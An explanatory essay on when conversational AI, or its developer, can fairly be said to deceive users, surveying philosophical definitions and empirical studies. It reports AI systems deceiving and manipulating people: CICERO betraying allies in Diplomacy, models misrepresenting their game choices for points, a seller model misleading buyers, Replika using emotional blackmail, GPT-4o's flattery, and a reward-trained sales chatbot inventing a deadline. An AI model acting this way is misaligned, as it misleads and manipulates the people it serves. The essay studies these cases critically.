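Ethicists do not generally treat anthropomorphism as a kind of deception, though some writers do, as in the framework of "levels of anthropomorphic deception". In October 2025, Ferrario and colleagues searched for work on the ethics of humanlike conversational systems and found 22 studies that met their criteria. Across these studies, deception "is not treated as synonymous with anthropomorphisation". Some researchers argue that particular designs deceive, including by "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which designers exploit people's tendency to anthropomorphise. Others discuss confusion and false beliefs without alleging deception in the strict, intent-based sense.

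The review also found that 12 of the 22 studies gave no explicit theory of anthropomorphism. Seven relied mainly on the account by Epley and colleagues, and two drew on Dennett's intentional stance. The 12 studies judge the ethics of anthropomorphism without stating why it occurs, which makes it hard to tell whether any remedy they propose would work. The sample is small and mostly recent, with 17 studies from 2025, and only six studies report empirical research. The reviewers excluded commentaries and did not assess the quality of the studies.

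Beatrice Marchegiani's *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs* (2025), one of the 22, makes the case for doing without the charge of deception. In Ferrario and colleagues' summary, it argues that the central problem is "anthropomorphic false beliefs" and their effect on users' autonomy. If deception requires an intention to mislead, a chatbot that people anthropomorphise may not always involve deception. Even without that intention, someone who decides what to confide or whose advice to follow based on a false belief about the other party has less control over the decision than they think.

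Marchegiani had first linked false belief to autonomy in a narrower case. In a March 2024 essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, she argued that companies should make sure users know when they are talking to a machine. She cited a 2023 study in which people could tell humans and chatbots apart 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would remove the particular false belief that it is human.

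Other false beliefs can persist after the disclosure. A user may know that a companion app is software and still believe that it understands them or is loyal to them. Weizenbaum's secretary may have been such a user, though her story does not show what she believed about ELIZA.

Beliefs of this kind can lead people to apply social norms where they do not belong. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) describes how people assign a chatbot a social role, such as friend or therapist, that requires abilities it lacks. The paper compares this to a popular entomology teacher and amateur clarinettist who has to teach a music history class. The teacher speaks confidently and the students respond as if to an expert, and together they create the appearance of expertise that the teacher does not have.

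Thinking of a chatbot as a friend may carry practical risks. A friend is obliged to keep a secret, and a user may assume the chatbot has the same obligation, although the company might store the messages or use them for training. Telling the user who can read the messages corrects this assumption in a way that a banner reading "you are talking to an AI" does not.

Marchegiani's argument lets critics object to a design without proving what its developers intended, which outsiders can rarely do. They do need evidence that users hold a false belief. If users enjoy pretending that the app is a friend, but make no decisions on the assumption that it is one, the argument gives no reason to think that they have lost any autonomy. The argument also doesn't settle whether the company is to blame, so a regulator who wants to punish the company, rather than have it change a message, may still need to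 show that it knew about the false belief or meant to cause it.

### Whether the word assumes a mistake

Some people object to the word "anthropomorphism" because it seems to dismiss an attribution before anyone has examined it. If a user says that a chatbot understood a question and a critic answers "you're anthropomorphising", the critic has implied that the user is wrong without saying why.

The formal definitions of anthropomorphism do not require the attribution of humanlike qualities to be false. Epley and colleagues define it as imbuing the behaviour of non-human agents with humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions, and Freire and colleagues' definition expressly covers warranted and unwarranted attributions. But writers who use the word often still imply an error. DeVrio and colleagues, for instance, define it neutrally as the attribution of humanlike qualities,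 then write that anthropomorphism adds to the hype that AI "possesses capabilities it does not."

Part of the trouble is that "human characteristic" can mean either a characteristic that only humans have or one that humans share with non-humans. Pain is a human characteristic in the second sense, so a person who says that an injured dog is in pain correctly attributes a human characteristic to a non-human. In the first sense, every such attribution would be false by definition, and calling a claim anthropomorphism would settle an empirical question without evidence.

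A writer who keeps the word "anthropomorphism" can avoid ambiguity by saying whether the attribution is justified and why. For example, "users attribute memory to the app, correctly, because it stores notes on earlier chats" and "users attribute affection to the app, and nobody has shown that it feels any" both describe anthropomorphism in the formal sense, but only the second describes a possible mistake.

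Freire and colleagues recommend assessing each capacity separately. A user who says "It understands me" could mean that the app identified the subject of a message, recalled a remark from last week or felt sympathy. A tester can check the first two with a few conversations, but not the third.

Freire and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how evidence can support a specific attribution. Researchers trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model keeps track of the board, even though people do that too, but the experiment doesn't support saying that it enjoys the game.

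Researchers disagree more about whether such a model knows anything. Yildirim and Paul, two cognitive scientists, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that enable useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that attributing even part of humanlike knowledge to them is misguided and dangerous. Both sides could accept the narrower statement that the Othello model's moves depend on an internal record of the board, while still disagreeing about "knowledge".

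The same approach applies to reasoning. Freire and colleagues cite studies in which language models failed at abstraction or at transferring what they had learned to new tasks, and conclude that attributions of humanlike reasoning lack sufficient support. These findings concern the models tested, and they date quickly. When a current model works through a difficult problem it has not seen before and gets it right, "it reasoned its way to the answer" may be correct in a functional sense, even if the process differs from a person's.

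Describing capacities separately has a drawback, because users don't keep them separate. Ferrario and colleagues criticise the ethical literature for treating attributions of knowledge, feeling and social ability one at a time, when these shape each other in a conversation. A user who notices that the app remembered a birthday may infer that it cares. The belief that it remembered is correct, and may be what makes the belief that it cares so strong. A capacity-by-capacity description should therefore record this inference as well as the two beliefs.

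The presumption of error also affects how people interpret research on users. Phillips and de Visser suggest that greater exposure to humanlike robots, and a better understanding of how they work, may restrain what people attribute to them over time. But work on language models that Freire and colleagues cite found that many users attribute some degree of conscious experience to the models, and that these attributions increase with familiarity and frequency of use. Someone who assumes the attributions are false will see an error that grows with exposure, while someone who doesn't could suggest that frequent users have seen more of what the systems can do. The finding fits both interpretations because the researchers measured users' beliefs, not whether the systems are conscious.

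## When to say that the developer deceives

"The company deceived its users" is an accusation, unlike "users anthropomorphised the app", and whether it is fair depends partly on how "deceive" is defined. One dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is so broad that a white object could deceive people by looking red in a certain light. Many philosophers prefer a narrower definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* treats as the traditional one. By this definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

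### The standard definition, condition by condition

"Deceive" is a success verb, so somebody has to end up with a false belief. A customer who sees pulsing dots in a support chat may falsely believe that a person is typing. If another customer knows that it is a bot and takes the dots to mean "please wait", the company has not deceived that customer, though it may have tried to.

The company must also have meant to produce the belief. The dots alone are weak evidence of this, because a designer may only have wanted to show that the message had arrived. Holding back a finished reply for as long as a person would need to type it is stronger evidence, though the designer might answer that instant replies unsettle people.

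The third condition, that the deceiver knows or believes that the belief is false, causes more trouble with "I missed you". A developer who is sure that software has no feelings meets it, but an undecided developer does not. The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a version that requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's version, Michael has deceived her.

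A company therefore can't rebut a charge of deception just by saying it doesn't know whether its app has feelings. But deception also requires the user's belief to be false, and if nobody knows whether the app has feelings, nobody knows whether the company deceived anyone about them. A critic has a stronger case with a narrower belief, such as that the app spent the week thinking about the user. For a plain chatbot, that belief is false and the developer knows it.

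A person can deceive someone without making a false statement, either by wearing a police uniform when they aren't an officer or by paltering, which means using a true statement to imply something false. An app that stores the date of a user's last visit can accurately display "It's been seven days!" The company has paltered if it chose that line so that users would imagine someone counting the days, and they do.

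Some philosophers also require that the deceiver produce the evidence for the false belief. In one example, Andrew gets Ben to read a book that claims to prove there are vampires in England. Under this condition, Andrew deceived Ben if he wrote the book, but not if he only passed on someone else's. An airline that puts another company's model on its website is like Andrew passing on someone else's book. If the airline writes a system prompt that gives the model a name and a cheerful personality, it has produced some of the evidence itself. The condition may be too lenient, since someone who chooses a book because it will mislead the reader seems at fault even if they didn't write it.

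Carson considers a broader definition that includes causing someone to keep a false belief. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also include deception by omission, such as not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus. Critics reply that leaving people ignorant is not the same as leaving them mistaken. If a companion app never mentions that it stores messages, a user who has not thought about storage is ignorant, while one who assumes that the app deletes everything is mistaken. The company's silence helps to maintain the second user's false belief.

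### Starting from the person who is mistaken

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) start from the person who holds the false belief, so they don't need to prove what a company intended. If someone believes that a robot has emotions and cares about them, the Sharkeys call this deception even if no one intended the belief.

One of the Sharkeys' examples is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued in 2017 that Paro involves no deception, because it can give comfort without anyone intending users to think it is a real seal. The Sharkeys agree that the manufacturers had no such intention, but reply that Paro gives some people another false impression, that it has feelings or a mind, and that this is enough to count as deception.

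The argument's supporting cases come from care homes and from nature. Some people with dementia come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their beds for it, although its makers designed it for children. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat, but it has the markings of the monarch butterfly, which birds recognise as inedible. Evolution produced the resemblance, and no one intended it.

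According to the Sharkeys, the viceroy butterfly's markings give it an evolutionary advantage because they fool birds, so the birds' mistake helps explain why the markings persist. The doll, however, would look the same if no adult had ever mistaken it for a baby. When a chatbot developer tests several greetings and keeps the one that brings back the most users, that greeting may be closer to the butterfly's markings than to the doll, provided it works by making users think the app missed them.

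The effect-based account has a practical advantage because a care home can act when residents say the robot loves them, without evidence of what the developer intended. It also separates whether deception occurred from whether it was wrong. Sorell and Draper object to deception in robotics only when the deceiver manipulates people for the deceiver's own ends. The Sharkeys judge deception by its likely effect on individuals and society. A show robot may deceive its audience harmlessly, but a companion robot does harm if relatives visit an older person less because the robot seems to be company enough, even if its designers meant well. The Sharkeys admit that some of their predictions are speculative, because no one could ethically test them by raising children with only robots for company.

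The main objection is that the account counts every misunderstanding as deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. If only effects count, Steffi has deceived him. The Sharkeys could accept this, since they don't think all deception is wrong. But most people hear "deceived" as an accusation, and Steffi has done nothing wrong. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent, so that word can describe the effect without implying blame.

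A narrower effect-based account would count only some misunderstandings as deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal to call it deception when a model persistently gives misleading answers in contexts where users predictably misinterpret them. Steffi's ambiguous remark was a single slip, and she had no reason to expect Paul to misread it. A daily "I missed you" to lonely users is persistent, and it may well be predictable that they will misread it.

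### Three claims inside the deception objection

Intent-based and effect-based definitions of deception both require a false belief, but people who object that emotional robots are deceptive often don't say which belief they mean. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Mark Coeckelbergh divides this "deception objection" into three logically independent claims: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not.

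Coeckelbergh denies that current robots can intend to deceive, because he thinks intention requires consciousness. Any intention must then belong to the designers, and he thinks they usually aim for natural communication with the machine rather than deception. How well this defends them depends on why the communication feels natural. If users would happily chat with a warm-sounding app whatever they believed about it, their false beliefs are a by-product. But if they chat only because they think it cares, the designers' plan depends on that false belief, and wanting natural conversation doesn't excuse it.

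The claim that robotic emotions are unreal could mean that they did not originate in a living body. Coeckelbergh grants this but doubts that it matters, since people happily respond to the emotions of characters in films and games. The claim could also mean that the emotions do not express an inner self. He answers that the inner self is a fairly recent Western idea and that humans may not have one either. The comparison with films is less convincing for a companion app, because users may tell it their secrets in response to its apparent affection, which people don't do with film characters.

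Coeckelbergh argues that the complaint about robots pretending to be another kind of entity assumes a sharp line between what a robot is and how it appears. He draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. A robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to give one appearance priority. He also finds it paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented users that their experience is an illusion. His reply has some force in disputes over the word "companion", but none in disputes over whether a person is typing or whether the company stores the chat, because those facts are the same in the laboratory and at home.

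The claims are independent, so a critic can make one without the others. An app labelled as software on every screen does not pretend to be a person, but its "I missed you" still expresses an emotion it may not have. Coeckelbergh advises designers to avoid provoking any of the three complaints if they want people to trust their robots. He later compared such technology to stage magic, with designers and users as co-performers (Coeckelbergh, 2018).

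### Danaher's three types

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher (2020) sorts robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about. He defines it as a robot's use of a signal, such as a sentence or a humanlike gesture, in a way that violates the usual expectations about that signal and serves an ulterior end. That end may be the robot's or a third party's. To find out which, Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters.

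The table gives an example of each type from Danaher's paper, with an invented chatbot case beside it.

| Type | What the signal does | Danaher's example | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Misrepresents the world outside the robot | A diagnostic robot misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment | A hotel's chatbot says that one room is left when there are twenty |
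| Superficial state deception | Suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | A robot appears to look at someone but cannot see | An app with no feelings says "I missed you" |
| Hidden state deception | Conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has | A robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording | A voice assistant says that it is asleep while it records |

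Danaher considers external state deception important in practice but philosophically ordinary, because the rules for human deceivers should apply here too. More surprisingly, he thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports an experiment on all three types.

Danaher's argument rests on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. People have no direct access to each other's feelings. His partner can judge whether he loves her only from what he says and does. If that evidence is good enough for humans, anyone who rejects it for robots needs a reason, and he doesn't think biology provides one. Some people behave normally despite missing much of the usual brain tissue, and no one dismisses their feelings. He finds it hard to see why anyone should dismiss the feelings of a person who behaved normally with no brain tissue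 at all. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as if it cares, people are warranted in believing that it does. He presents this as a thesis about evidence and takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

An affectionate signal is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot, but it can mislead if it does not fit the rest of the robot's behaviour. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, so an observer should check whether its gaze follows people round the room and whether it can describe their clothes. Similarly, a robot that expresses affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend.

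Danaher's view protects companion apps less than their developers might hope. Suppose that an app sends "I missed you" to every user on the seventh day of absence and shows no other sign of noticing the absence. This behaviour is neither complete nor consistent enough to support a belief in longing. The view also creates obligations for any company that relies on it. Danaher argues that if robots can be real friends, they owe their users loyalty, and that manufacturers who market them as friends should not be allowed to avoid this duty. He therefore regards hidden state deception by such a robot as betrayal. An example would be an app that invited users to share secrets with it as a friend and quietly passed them to advertisers.

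Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, replies that Danaher's approach gives no way to tell when superficial state deception occurs. To decide whether a robot's affection is complete and consistent, an observer has to compare it with something, presumably human affection. The observer must then decide which behaviours matter and how much, and can't do so from behaviour alone.

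Musiał gives the example of a couple, A and B. B treats A lovingly in every way but refuses to marry, and A concludes that the love is not genuine. If B then marries A but becomes less attentive, A may still come to believe the love is genuine. Or the couple may separate, and B may treat a new partner, C, exactly as before, still refusing to marry, but C may find the love genuine. A and C are judging B's reasons, which they have to infer, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

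In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) argued that the design process and the designer's intentions should count as evidence about a robot, along with its behaviour. Musiał, who builds on this argument, says Danaher has since accepted that people may reason from behaviour to its best explanation, but still holds that behaviour is sufficient evidence.

Musiał's point is especially strong for language models. People often write "I missed you", so a model trained on their text can produce the sentence whether or not anything in the model resembles missing someone. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model has feelings, though this doesn't prove that it has none. To judge whether the model has something like the feeling or only learned the phrase, an observer needs to know where the behaviour came from.

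### Dishonest anthropomorphism and deceptive patterns

People assume that someone who looks away is no longer watching them. A developer can exploit that assumption by giving a robot eyes on the front and a camera elsewhere. The law review article "Averting Robot Eyes", by Margot Kaminski and three colleagues, proposed a principle of "honest anthropomorphism" to prevent such tricks. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, developed the idea into a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms it can cause, to help engineers and regulators protect consumers.

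Users may expect a chatbot that sounds like a friend to forget most of a conversation within weeks, as a friend would, but the app may keep every word. Leong and Selinger's remedy, as Danaher describes it, is for robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

Danaher objects that "dishonest anthropomorphism" lumps together pretending to have a capacity and concealing one. Writers who use the term should therefore say which they mean, because the two claims need different evidence. An engineer can establish whether a camera was recording, but there is no agreed test for whether an app's affection is real.

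A deceptive pattern, or dark pattern, is a design that exploits people's cognitive biases to push them into actions they do not want. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite research that recorded chatbots on the companion app Replika using emotional blackmail to keep users talking.

A deceptive pattern can work without deceiving anyone. Suppose a user says goodbye, the app answers "So soon?", and the user stays another ten minutes out of guilt, despite knowing that the app is software. The user has no false belief, so neither the intent-based nor the effect-based definition applies. If the company chose the reply for this effect, "The company manipulated its users" would describe the problem better.

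### Banal deception

The media scholar Simone Natale thinks deception is a normal part of how people use media. Natale (2021) introduced the term "banal deception" in the book *Deceitful Media*, which argues that voice assistants fit into users' habits by relying on users' own projections and stereotypes. For instance, a user who hears a name and a woman's voice may picture a personality and so find the device easier to use. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2025) questions the assumption that deception happens only when communication goes wrong.

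Umbrello and Natale (2024), in *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI*, contrast banal deception with "strong" deception. Babel and colleagues describe the two as ends of a continuum. Umbrello and Natale point out that conversational systems lead users to attribute gender, personality and empathy to them even when no one intends harm, and that the effects are often useful. They want designers to use banal deception for social good while avoiding its risks.

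The idea of banal deception draws attention to ordinary design choices that people would miss if they looked only for malicious developers. It also makes the word "deception" less informative. If everyone who talks to a voice assistant experiences deception, a report that a company deceived its users gives readers little new information. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems*, broaden the term further by applying it to false, inaccurate or misleading information from language models. The term then covers both a wrong date in a history answer and a soothing voice, which have different causes and need different remedies.

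The continuum also doesn't show where a developer starts to deserve blame. The same cheerful voice may matter little to someone setting a kitchen timer but a great deal to someone with no one else to talk to. A writer who calls a feature "banal deception" should explain that the term is Natale's and implies no malice, since most readers will otherwise assume the usual meaning of "deception".

### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

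Babel and colleagues offer designers a more detailed scale, which ranks systems by what each one claims about itself, in words or through its design. A system claims humanlikeness if it looks or talks like a person, agency if it presents itself as acting on its own goals, and selfhood if it presents itself as having emotions or a lasting identity. Each claim presupposes the ones before it.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When the framework would allow it |
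|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Neither humanlikeness nor agency | A robot vacuum cleaner that does not speak | Machinelike tasks such as cleaning and delivery |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" before a recommendation | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correcting users who infer more | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits |
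| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | "I will miss you if you die", to someone considering suicide | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

At every level, users or their guardians should give explicit consent. Babel and colleagues suggest seeking it through a conversation about the system's methods and risks instead of a clause in a user agreement.

One sentence can change a system's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" claims humanlikeness, agency and selfhood, but if it adds that it is only a robot and can't love things, it returns to Level 1. The framework places Replika at Level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them, so "I missed you" belongs there too. "I think the second one is stronger" fits Level 2.

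Babel and colleagues classify an experiment that suggests why a company might want a higher level. A small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it said it would be happy if people used its guess than when it reported its computer vision system's count.

The scale is a limited measure of deception because it ranks what systems claim, not what users believe. A reminder that moves a chatbot down to Level 1 may not change the user's attachment, and the Sharkeys doubt that even continuous reminders would prevent people from becoming attached to robots. The scale also does not measure concealment. A silent vacuum cleaner that secretly sent floor plans to advertisers would still be at Level 0, although its owner would have more reason to complain than the owner of one that claimed to love vacuuming.

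Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether AI can be sentient, yet they call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" at present. On most definitions, a speaker lies only if they believe the statement is false. An agnostic could more consistently say that companies have no good grounds for letting their products claim emotions.

### Between deliberate and accidental

Babel and colleagues define deception as "a deliberate act" to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue. But they also count anthropomorphic design as deception whether the designer's use of it is "intentional or unintentional". A deliberate act can't be unintentional, so either the definition is too narrow or some of the designs they criticise are not deception.

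They come close to an answer when they write that designers often treat humanlikeness as "nice to have" without acknowledging their "sin of omission". This could describe designers who never considered the effect on users or designers who knew about it and did nothing. The table separates these cases, and every row assumes there is evidence that users held the belief and that it was false.

| What the developer knew or wanted | A fair description |
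|---|---|
| Wanted users to form the false belief, knowing it to be false | The company deceived its users. |
| Knew that users formed it, but kept the feature for another reason | The company knowingly let the feature mislead users. |
| Suspected that users formed it and chose not to check | The company recklessly misled its users. |
| Should have foreseen it but did not | The company carelessly misled its users. |
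| Could not reasonably have foreseen it | Users misunderstood the feature. |

A developer can be blamed for negligence without having deceived anyone. The Sharkeys hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful false beliefs that they should have foreseen. For example, someone who builds a robot pet to amuse children should expect some of them to think it is alive. Blaming developers for negligence fills the gap in responsibility that Babel and colleagues leave. But a designer who fails to think about users has not set out to fool them, just as a driver who fails to check the mirror has not hit another car on purpose.

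The case is harder when a developer learns that users take "I missed you" literally and leaves the message in place. The developer then sends every later copy knowing how users take it. If the definition of deception includes omission, intentionally letting people keep a false belief is enough. The developer also does more than a parent who stays silent about Santa Claus, because the app keeps giving users new evidence for the belief.

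However, knowing that something will happen is different from intending it. The Sharkeys cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that a machine's "I love you" can involve deception that its makers foresaw but did not intend. One test is whether the developer's reason for keeping the message depends on users believing it. If the developer would be just as content for every user to see through the message, the false belief is a side effect. If the message would then lose its value to the developer, the developer now intends the false belief and is deceiving users by the traditional definition too, even if the message first got into the app by accident.

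By this test, any belief in GPT-4o's flattery was a side effect of OpenAI's decision to keep the March 2025 version, because the reported reason was to preserve the model's technical gains, and that did not depend on anyone believing the flattery. If some users took the praise as an honest assessment of their ideas, the evidence supports saying that OpenAI knowingly let the model mislead them. Saying that OpenAI deceived them would require further evidence, such as internal messages showing that managers kept the flattery because users believed it and came back for more. A court or regulator may apply a legal standard of deception that differs from the ordinary meaning used here.

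## When to say that the system deceives

A sales chatbot can start falsely telling customers that an offer ends tonight without anyone at the company having thought of the line. If the developer rewards the model for sales and the claim increases them, training will make the claim more common. Until someone at the company notices, "the company deceived its customers" is hard to support, and "customers misunderstood" unfairly blames the customers. Many AI researchers would say that the system deceives customers.

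The traditional definition of deception requires an intention and a belief, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has either. Under the intentional stance, people can attribute both to a program to predict its behaviour, but a useful prediction is not enough to justify a charge of deception. Researchers have therefore written definitions that a tester can apply by observing what a system does and what happens to the people who rely on it.

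### Definitions that do not assume a mind

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The outcome might be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. On this definition, the system doesn't have to want anything, as long as the false beliefs form a regular pattern that serves something in its training or operation.

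Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest. Playing as France, CICERO first agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone did so, and then told Germany that they could attack. The order of the messages rules out the explanation that CICERO made an honest promise and later changed its plan. In a weaker example, a player asked CICERO where it had been after a ten-minute outage, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The answer was false, but it is weak evidence of a pattern because it is a single excuse of a kind that people often type.

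Park and colleagues anticipate the objection that language models only play roles or only predict the next word. They reply that the danger is the same under either description, because some roles are deceptive and some predictions, unlike others, leave readers with false beliefs. They think some current systems may well have beliefs and goals, but their definition of deception doesn't require this.

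The definition is very broad. It covers sycophancy, so GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 would count as deception by the system if users regularly believed it, whatever OpenAI intended. It also covers models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis.

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition with more parts, based on the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on that belief. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaller, the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and that belief does not match the signaller's own.

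This definition avoids intention, but a tester still has to find out what the signaller believes. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true. Suppose a shop's chatbot has data that wrongly lists the shop as closed on Mondays, but it tells a customer that the shop is open then. The customer visits on Monday, finds it open and buys something. The signal meets all the conditions, although the customer believed nothing false and most people would call it a failed attempt to deceive.

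Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also borrowed an idea from animal research and built an experiment on it. They count a model's output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting recipient acted on it. They had 18 models play simple two-player games, with no instruction to deceive. In each game, the model picks A or B, sends the other player a message, and then waits for that player's choice. In one game the model wins if the picks match and the other player wins if they differ, so a model that has picked A gains by announcing B.

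This experiment is useful because of its comparisons. In one version every reward was zero, and in another the other player had already chosen, so a false message could achieve nothing. All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when they could gain points by it. Carelessness alone would not explain this increase. Models that were better at reasoning tended to misrepresent their choice more often. But these were games with stated rewards, and some of the models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, are now old.

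Other researchers measure deception only by its effect on the listener's beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one model act as a house seller trying to arrange a viewing and another act as the buyer. After each turn, a language model estimated what the buyer now believed about the house, and the researchers compared this with the facts. Across four kinds of dialogue and eight models, about 26% of turns were deceptive even when the prompt set a harmless-looking goal. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tested, but it doesn't explain why the seller said what it did.

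### Ward's three conditions

Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, brought belief and intention back into the definition but explained both in terms of behaviour. As Starace and colleagues restate it, a system S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe that the proposition is true.

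On this account, a system believes a claim when it acts as though it observes the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. To test for belief, it is enough to change the facts that reach the system and see whether its behaviour changes, as one could with a thermostat.

Intention also has a behavioural test. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. The test is to suppose that the outcome would happen whichever course the agent chose. If an alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent chose the original course to bring the outcome about.

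The requirement that S does not believe the proposition excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong date in the company's database, and the chatbot repeats that date to a customer and otherwise behaves as though it were right. The customer forms a false belief, but the chatbot has not deceived anyone.

The restated conditions have a gap because they don't connect the false belief to the decision the system intends to influence. Suppose a chatbot wins a sale by offering a genuine discount to a customer who wrongly believes, from an old newspaper article, that the company is family-owned. The chatbot caused the purchase on purpose, the customer believes something false, and the chatbot doesn't believe it. All three conditions hold, but no one would call this deception. Starace and colleagues close the gap by requiring, in their own definition, that a deceptive algorithm cause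 the target to accept the false proposition.

### A sales chatbot that invents a deadline

Suppose a chatbot tells customers that an offer ends tonight, when it runs for another month. The claim raises the probability of a purchase from 0.10 to 0.15. The chatbot gains 100 points from a sale and loses 1 point by making the claim, perhaps because its training slightly penalised pressure on customers.

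| | Claims that the offer ends tonight | Stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Score as things are | 0.15 × 100 − 1 = 14 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Score if the purchase probability is 0.15 either way | 0.15 × 100 − 1 = 14 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |

The false claim currently scores 14 and honesty scores 10. Once the higher purchase probability is guaranteed, honesty scores 15 and the false claim scores 14, so the chatbot no longer has a reason to make the claim. The purchase was therefore the reason for the claim, and by Ward's test the chatbot caused the purchase intentionally.

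For the chatbot to deceive a customer, the customer must also believe the claim while the chatbot does not. A tester could check whether the chatbot believes it by asking it to schedule a reminder for the last day of the offer. If it picks the right day next month, and picks a different day when the tester changes the date in its data, it is acting on the true date while telling customers something else.

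The verdict would change if training had also rewarded urgent language for its own sake, with 6 extra points whenever the chatbot sounds urgent. The false claim would then score 20 and honesty still 10. With the purchase probability fixed at 0.15 whichever it says, the claim would still score 20 and honesty only 15, so the chatbot would make the claim anyway. The extra sales would be a side effect of the rewarded style. Customers would be misled as much as before, so "the chatbot misleads customers" would remain true, but the evidence would no longer show that it makes the claim to get the sale.

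Real chatbots don't come with a table of scores, so a tester has to approximate the comparison. One way is to tell the chatbot in some conversations that the customer has already paid, and count how often the claim still appears. If the claim almost disappears, the sale was probably the reason for it.

### The same test for the developer

Starace and colleagues apply the intention test at the level of design. They count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its structure. The test can therefore apply to the developer of the sales chatbot as well as to the chatbot.

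Suppose that the developer tries two versions on 1,000 customers each. The version that invents a deadline makes 150 sales worth 15,000, or 14,000 after complaints that cost 1,000. The honest version makes 100 sales worth 10,000. The developer knows that the deadline is false and releases the version that invents it for the sake of the extra sales. If both versions had made 150 sales, the developer would have released the honest one, because it would have brought in 15,000 rather than 14,000.

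Both the chatbot and the developer meet the test for deception, so "the system deceives" and "the developer deceives" can both be true, and proving that the system deceives does not clear the developer.

Sometimes only the developer or only the system deceives. If a programmer writes a banner that always reads "Offer ends tonight", the banner has no alternatives to choose between, so only the people who put it there can have deceived anyone. If the developer trained the chatbot on sales and never saw the claim, the chatbot may meet the test for deception while the developer does not. Starace and colleagues would still hold the developer responsible, since they say that not knowing about an algorithm's deceptive function is no excuse, but that would be blame for carelessness rather than deception. They also argue that the developer defines what the algorithm operates on, which is true of a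 scripted program but much less true of a language model.

### The critics' standard of evidence

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have been too quick to describe models as schemers and deceivers. It compares their work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes until Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to succeed with a chimp called Nim, reviewed his videos and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing.

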